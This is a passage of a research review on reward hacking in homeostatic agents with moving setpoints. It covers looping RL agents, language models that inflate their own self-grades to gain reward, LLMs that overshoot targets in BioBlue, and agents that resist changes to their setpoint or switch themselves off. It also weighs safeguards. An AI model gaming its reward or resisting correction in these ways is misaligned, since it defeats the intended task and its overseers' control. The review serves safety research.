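In another of Metoyer's comparisons, which is more relevant to a moving setpoint, some DoorKey agents received a fixed bonus for every pick-up. The total bonus had no limit because the agent lost no reward when the need returned. All 20 runs ended in the loop, with about 297 pick-ups per episode, even though normalisation was off. A setpoint shift creates a similar incentive if the agent loses no reward when the shift increases its need.

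Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed. One was that agents get stuck in the loop because they discover it before they find the goal. If so, starting agents in the goal room early in training should have reduced looping, but 10 of 20 still looped, compared with 9 of 20 without this change. Another was that agents would learn faster if their needs grew back. They learned just as fast when the needs never grew back, which suggests that the one-time rewards for finding the key and opening the door had helped them.

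Metoyer recorded most of these predictions before training, although the only evidence of the timing is Metoyer's own record. Many of the predictions were wrong, which would be unlikely if Metoyer had invented them afterwards. A software fault left door openings unrewarded during the first episode in each of the 16 copies of the environment that trained in parallel. Its effect on learning is unknown, but it affected runs with and without the reset, so it is unlikely to explain the large difference between them.

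### A drug in the game of Snake

In an earlier study, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to produce addiction in an artificial agent directly. They added a "drug" to Snake, a game in which a snake grows by eating seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A seed earns 20 points and lengthens the snake by 1 square. The drug earns more points but lengthens the snake by several squares, which makes the rest of the game harder.

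Behzadan and colleagues' agent has no needs and no setpoint. The drug gives it a reward now and a loss later, so the setup tests whether an agent gives too little weight to delayed losses. They took the idea from Redish's model of addiction, in which the drug's prediction error never goes away. Their reward rule leaves that feature out, so the drug is just a larger reward.

One group of agents trained with a weak drug, worth 1.5 times as much as a seed, and another with a strong drug, worth 6 times as much. Both groups ate slightly more of the drug than of the seeds, but the difference was not significant. Both also scored lower than agents in a game where the drug did nothing. The lower scores are weak evidence of addiction, because the drug also made the game harder by lengthening the snake.

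Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addiction:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here k is the drug's value relative to a seed, n² is the number of squares on the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length. On their 8-by-8 board, with a starting length of 4, the right-hand side is 60. They chose k = 6 for the strong drug to satisfy the condition, but with γ = 0.9 the left-hand side is only 5.6, and k would have to exceed 55. They also require the drug to add more than k squares to the snake, so a single dose would then nearly fill the board. Agents could become addicted even if the condition is not met, but the experiment does not show that they did.

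### Language models that grade themselves

A language model can control its reward more directly if the reward is the grade it gives its own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, do simple arithmetic and judge whether film reviews were positive. After each answer, the model graded itself from 0 to 1. In one version of the training, that grade was the reward, while in another the model still graded itself but the reward came from an outside score.

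The effect was largest for summaries. The models' grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 on average when the grade was the reward, and by 0.55 when it did not count. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05. A model trained only on the outside score scored 0.20 on that measure. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a model can inflate its reward and still do the task.

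The 0.55 gap may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the outside score for summaries measures how many words they share with a reference summary, and even a good summary can share few. The increase from 0.55 to 0.92 is better evidence, because the models graded themselves the same way in both versions and only the effect of the grade on reward differed.

Unlike the agents in Metoyer's experiments, these models were doing what their reward favoured. A grade of 1 earns the maximum reward whatever the answer, and Africa and Ting prove that giving that grade is the best policy when honest grades would be lower. The model can collect this reward again in every round, so the total has no limit, whereas relief does. But the model has no need to satisfy, and it repeats the behaviour because the reward is always available.

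### Experiments with moving targets

No published experiment appears to have let a learning agent choose whether to move its own setpoint, though several come close. The simulated rat in the 2017 cocaine model raises its setpoint by taking the drug, but it never has to choose between that drug and one that leaves the setpoint unchanged.

The simulated sea slug's reward circuit adapts to the drug, much as a setpoint might, but the slug earns no reward for reducing its distance from a target. The slug approached the drug at most levels of hunger and withdrawal, and Gribkova and colleagues concluded that it took the drug mainly because it had learned to prefer it.

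Other researchers have changed the target themselves. The review *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders* describes small robots that Lewis and colleagues used to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. The robots had to maintain their energy, physical integrity and the condition of their outer surface, which they looked after by grooming. When the researchers raised the target for the surface, the robots groomed more, and many ran out of energy while grooming. A slight increase, however, improved the robots' average well-being.

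*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) studied agents whose standards rise with experience. One part of an agent's reward is the amount it receives minus the amount it has learned to expect. Another part compares the amount it receives with an aspiration level that the designer sets.

In a grid world where the food sometimes moved, agents with both parts collected 2,846 units of reward on average, compared with 840 for ordinary agents. Rising expectations helped the agents with both parts move on when the food disappeared. In a simpler four-square version, ordinary agents came to value the food square at 100, while agents with both parts valued it at only about 1, so the ordinary agents took much longer to give up on it after the food had gone.

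These agents judge reward against an expectation that they change, but they have no incentive to raise it, because a higher expectation makes the next reward smaller. By contrast, a setpoint shift that isn't penalized gives the agent more drive to reduce, and so more reward to gain.

An agent that chooses its own goals could raise a similar problem. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) argues that such an agent would repeatedly pick the nearest achievable goal if it only maximised value. He proposes rewarding the agent for doing better than it expected, so that a goal loses its appeal once the agent knows how to reach it. The intermediate terms in this reward cancel, as in drive reduction, if the agent's value estimates stay fixed while it calculates the reward.

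### A small experiment with two levers

A direct test needs only one internal state, one setpoint and two levers. Suppose the internal state starts at 0, the setpoint starts at 1 and the drive is the distance between them. The plain lever raises the internal state by 1. The shifting lever does the same and then raises the setpoint by 1. The agent sees the internal state and the setpoint, and can press a lever or wait on each of 20 steps. Each press subtracts 0.01 from the reward, so the agent has a reason to stop when pressing no longer helps.

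Researchers would train agents on three versions that differ only in the setpoint and the reward rule. Simple arithmetic gives the best policy for each.

| Version | Best policy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint fixed at 1, so the levers are identical | Press either lever once, then wait | 0.99 |
| Setpoint moves, shift charged | Press the plain lever once, then wait | 0.99 |
| Setpoint moves, shift uncharged | Press the shifting lever on every step | 19.80 |

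In the uncharged version, the last press can be on either lever because no steps remain in which to use the restored need.

The best policies are already known, so the experiment would test whether a standard learning algorithm finds them. Metoyer's results show that it might not. Researchers could use the same PPO settings and compare the trained agents with the best policy and with an agent that chooses at random. Keeping every episode to 20 steps would avoid a problem in Metoyer's counts, where agents that learned nothing passed the threshold for repeated pick-ups just because their episodes were long.

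If the agents sought the shift, they would use the shifting lever much more in the uncharged version than in the other two. If they pressed it constantly in all three versions, a failure of learning would be the more likely cause. Agents trained with γ = 0 would provide a further check, because they have no reason to prefer the lever that raises the setpoint, like the short-sighted robot with two docks. Some might still enter the loop by chance.

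The shifting lever could then replace the reset in DoorKey, and the needs could be allowed to fall below 0. Suppose each press reduced the drive by 0.1, and a setpoint shift then restored the drive without reducing the reward. At γ = 0.99, an agent that pressed the lever for all 640 steps would get a return of nearly 10, while one that finished the task and gained only ordinary relief would get at most 1.75. Abandoning the task would be the better policy, which it never was in Metoyer's experiments.

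## Designing and checking agents that regulate toward a target

Despite these failures, some researchers want artificial agents to have needs and setpoints, because an agent that can have enough of something has a reason to stop seeking it.

### The case for targets an agent can satisfy

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) compares two agents that make paperclips. One always gains from making another paperclip, so it never finishes. The other has a target of 100, gains nothing after the hundredth, and would lose by making many more. It can stop once it has met all its targets.

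Pihlakas proposes giving an agent several targets and penalising the squared distance from each. Suppose an agent is 6 units short of water and 2 short of food. One unit of water lowers the penalty by 11 and one unit of food lowers it by 3, so the agent drinks first. Once it is only 2 units short of water, a unit of either lowers the penalty by 3. Extra water never makes up for missing food, so the agent has no reason to pursue one target at the expense of the rest.

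Pihlakas also expects such agents to be easier to correct, since a satisfied agent has little reason to oppose a new target. That depends on how the agent plans, because a robot that judges its future by its current setpoint has reason to avoid an owner who wants to change that setpoint.

Appetite makes the idea attractive, because people's wants change many times a day and they rarely resist the change. Someone who has eaten loses interest in food and does something else, because each meal makes the next one less rewarding. If every meal also raised the setpoint by as much as it fed the person, the next meal would be just as rewarding as the last, and this limit on eating would disappear. A setpoint that can change therefore adds another way for regulation to fail.

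Pihlakas lists changing targets among the unsolved problems. Ideally, an agent would neither resist a change in its targets nor cause one, but the essay does not work out the details. Another unsolved problem is a target the agent can never reach, which takes all its attention because it is always the furthest from being met. A setpoint that rises with every act of relief creates such a target. If an agent has gaps of 10, 1 and 1, a unit of relief is worth 19 for the first need and 1 for each of the others, so the agent neglects the needs it could satisfy.

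A bounded target also protects only what the drive includes. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained an agent that controlled the only food and could either eat it or pass it to a helpless partner. When the drive covered only the agent's own energy, the agent rarely shared, even if it could see that its partner's energy was low. Adding half of the partner's drive to the agent's own led it to share and keep both alive. However, this also makes the reward depend on the partner's setpoint. If that setpoint could rise without reducing the agent's reward, the agent could gain reward by keeping its partner in need.

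### Tests of agents with fixed targets

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents small grid worlds that test whether agents can stop consuming once they have enough. In the simplest, eating always earns points. In another, eating still earns points, but the agent loses points when its food level is too low or too high. A third adds the same rule for drink.

Pihlakas trained agents for about a million steps with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), using three kinds of neural network for each. The language model GPT-4o-mini played a single trial from written descriptions. A program of handwritten rules provided a benchmark for a good score. The table gives average scores on layouts that changed between episodes, using the best network for each algorithm.

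| Agent | Food without limit | Food target | Food and drink targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini performed nearly perfectly when more food was always better, but no better than chance when there was a target. Keeping the layout fixed helped a little, and the best DQN agent then scored −72.91 with one target.

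Some of these agents probably starved rather than overate. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. Two of the A2C agents trained on a fixed layout got the same pair of scores. An agent that never ate or drank would get the same score wherever the food was, and would lose twice as much with two needs. The score of an agent that overate would depend on how soon it found the food. If this reading is right, those agents failed to meet their needs at all, which is a different problem from continuing to eat or drink after meeting them.

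*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small language models from 2024, on a task that only required choosing a number. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level with a target of 100, and the program then changed the level at random. The model could not lower the level, so if it was too high, the model had to wait. Each unit added earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance.

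Both models usually managed one level well. With two independent levels, they often did well for tens of steps and then let one keep rising past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second level 10,984 above its target by step 99 and was still adding 325 units a step. At the stated rates, those 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points.

The target never moved, and the reward strongly opposed what the model was doing, so neither a setpoint shift nor reward hacking explains the failure. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own earlier answers or fallen back on maximising, but they did not test either explanation. They published excerpts from failed runs but no overall failure rate, and today's models are far more capable. The experiment is still a warning that a short test can miss this kind of failure.

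### What each safeguard does to one robot

The setpoint stays fixed in all of these tests, but the effect of possible safeguards is easy to calculate for the robot whose only dock adds 10 watt-hours to both its charge and its setpoint on each visit. The robot starts with a charge of 50 and a setpoint of 80, and its battery doesn't drain. The drive is the plain distance between charge and setpoint, and γ is 0.9 unless stated. The reward leaves out the setpoint shift except in the last two rows, where a negligible penalty for driving to the dock breaks the tie between going and staying.

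| Design | Visits | Final charge | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Endless | No limit | 100 |
| Longer horizon (γ = 0.99) | Endless | No limit | 1,000 |
| Setpoint fixed at 80 | 3 | 80 | 27.1 |
| Setpoint capped at 100 | 5 | 100 | 41.0 |
| Setpoint rises by at most 2 per visit | 4 | 90 | 28.6 |
| Each visit costs 5 | Endless | No limit | 50 |
| Each visit costs 11 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Reward counts the shift | 0 | 50 | 0 |
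| Reward penalises the level of drive | 0 | 50 | −300 |

Counting the setpoint shift in the reward stops the loop, but the battery stays at 50 because this dock cannot close the gap. The robot also needs another dock. If the robot can lower its setpoint to 50, it gains 30 in reward for doing so, so counting the shift is safe only if the robot cannot lower its setpoint.

The end of a run also needs care. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that in tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero for shaping to leave the best policy unchanged. This rule suits shaping that is added to another reward. If drive reduction is the whole reward, however, the rule treats the final drive as zero regardless of the battery's charge. A robot that could end the run by switching itself off would then get the full reward of 30 at once, while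 one that recharged at an ordinary dock would get 27.1.

**Penalising the level of drive** removes the reward for creating a need and relieving it again. But it also penalises every step spent in need, so an agent that can end the run may do so to avoid the penalty. Without discounting, recharging from 50 to 80 at an ordinary dock loses 20 + 10 + 0 = 30 points, while switching off immediately loses none. If the reward instead counts changes in drive, including the final drive, recharging earns 30 points and switching off earns 0.

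**Fixing the setpoint** keeps the battery at 80, as the owner wanted, but prevents the robot from preparing for a long day by aiming for 90. A cap lets the robot raise the setpoint, but only up to a limit.

A cap does not prevent repetition if the setpoint can also fall. Suppose the robot has a charge of 100 and the setpoint drops from 100 to 90. The robot earns 10 by running the battery down to 90. The setpoint then returns to 100, and the robot earns another 10 by recharging. If the reward ignores both shifts, the robot can repeat this cycle forever, even though both setpoints are reasonable.

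**Limiting the setpoint's speed** works in the table because each visit adds 10 watt-hours and raises the setpoint by only 2. After four visits, the charge is above the setpoint. If the robot could choose how much to take, it would recharge up to its setpoint and then take 2 watt-hours a visit forever, for a return of 44.6. The limit reduces the reward from each later visit but doesn't stop the robot from visiting.

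Limiting how fast the setpoint can move can make reward hacking worse when the reward counts the setpoint's shift. Suppose pressing a lever relieves 1 unit of drive and raises the setpoint by 2. If the setpoint rises at once, the press is worth −1 and the agent doesn't press. If a limit of 0.1 units per step spreads the rise over 20 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the losses to a total of 0.88, so the press is worth +0.12 and the agent presses. A speed limit also delays changes that the owner wants, such as the higher setpoint for a long day.

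**Keeping the setpoint out of the agent's reach** requires preventing the agent's actions from changing it indirectly, as well as protecting the program that stores it. The robot never edits its setpoint, but visiting the dock still raises it. The designer could prevent this, for example, by letting only the owner's command change the setpoint, but then the robot could no longer adjust to conditions the owner hasn't noticed. An agent that can influence its owner may also still be able to change the setpoint. Scoring plans by the present setpoint removes one motive for changing it, but does not stop accidental shifts.

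**Penalizing the relieving act** is imprecise here because a useful visit and a harmful one both earn 10. A penalty below 10 still leaves the loop with a net reward, and a penalty above 10 also stops the robot from using an ordinary dock. In Metoyer's experiments, a penalty on the reset restored the task because the agents did not need the reset. But in the simplified grid, Metoyer found that the penalty at which the best policy gave up the reset roughly tripled when needs grew four times as fast. Penalizing the setpoint shift would be more precise than penalizing the visit. A penalty equal to the drive that the shift creates is the same as counting the shift in the reward.

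**Lengthening the horizon** makes the unprotected loop ten times more valuable, as the second row shows. A longer horizon does help when the reward includes the setpoint shift but the shift arrives late. The designer then has to know the delay, and the agent learns slowly from such distant consequences.

For an agent with a fixed job, the simplest safe choice is to fix the setpoint. If the setpoint has to change, I would be wary of relying on a cap or a speed limit alone. The owner should control the change, and the reward should account for any shift that the agent's actions still cause.

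### Reading a log of needs and actions

To find out why an agent keeps repeating an act, a designer should log the internal state and the setpoint at the start and end of each step, and the internal state immediately after the act. The designer can then work out how much the act added, how much decay removed and how far the setpoint moved. The log should also include the drive and the reward the agent received.

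The *BioBlue* logs also record the model's action separately from the random change. In one run, GPT-4o mini's second level was 27 above its target when the model added 8. The random change added 2, taking the level to 37 above. Because the target was fixed and the level was already too high, adding more relieved no need, which suggests the model failed to control the level.

In the following invented log, a robot's battery loses 2 watt-hours per step, and a visit to the dock adds 10. The drive is the absolute difference between the battery's charge and its target.

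| Step | Act | Charge at start | Setpoint at start | Gap at start | Added by dock | Lost to drain | Rise in setpoint | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visit | 70 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Wait | 78 | 88 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | Visit | 76 | 88 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Visit | 84 | 96 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | Wait | 92 | 104 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | Visit | 90 | 104 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
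| End or total | | 98 | 112 | 14 | 40 | 12 | 32 | 28 |

The battery's drain accounts for 12 of the 44 watt-hours of new drive, and the rising setpoint accounts for the other 32. Someone who saw only the gap and the visits might think the battery was draining quickly. If the setpoint had stayed at 80, two visits would have left the charge at 78 after six steps. Because the setpoint rose, the robot made four visits and its charge reached 98.

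The setpoint rose on every step with a visit and on neither of the two steps without one, which suggests that visiting causes the rise. With only six steps, this pattern could be a coincidence, so the designer should make the robot visit or wait at random times and check whether the setpoint still rises only when it visits.

A second fault is that the reward leaves out changes in drive caused by shifts in the setpoint. The gap began at 10 and ended at 14, so a reward that counted every change in drive would total −4. The recorded total is 28, and the difference of 32 equals the rise in the setpoint.

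The log does not show whether the robot has learned to exploit this. The robot visited on four of the six steps and earned 28. Visiting on every step would have earned 48, and deciding each visit by a coin toss would have earned 18 on average. But coin tosses would produce at least four visits about a third of the time. A longer log would show whether the robot visits more often than chance and whether it chooses this dock over one that doesn't change the setpoint.

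Acts per step are a better measure than acts per episode. Metoyer's first rule for spotting loops wrongly classified all ten runs of a comparison agent as looping because the episodes were long, even though that agent earned nothing for repeats. Total relief can also mislead, because it depends only on the drive at the start and end. Metoyer therefore replayed the trained agents that had the reset and measured their average drive throughout each episode. It was between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start, which showed that their needs had stayed low.

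The designer also needs to repeat the training many times. Pihlakas saw DQN agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, so a single good run is weak evidence that a design works.

Finally, the designer can fix the invented robot's setpoint at 80 and train it again. Once the battery reaches that level, one visit every five steps is enough to replace the charge it loses. If the visits fall to about that rate, the moving setpoint caused the extra visits. If the robot still visits on two steps out of three, it is overcharging its battery and losing reward, so the problem is in its learning.
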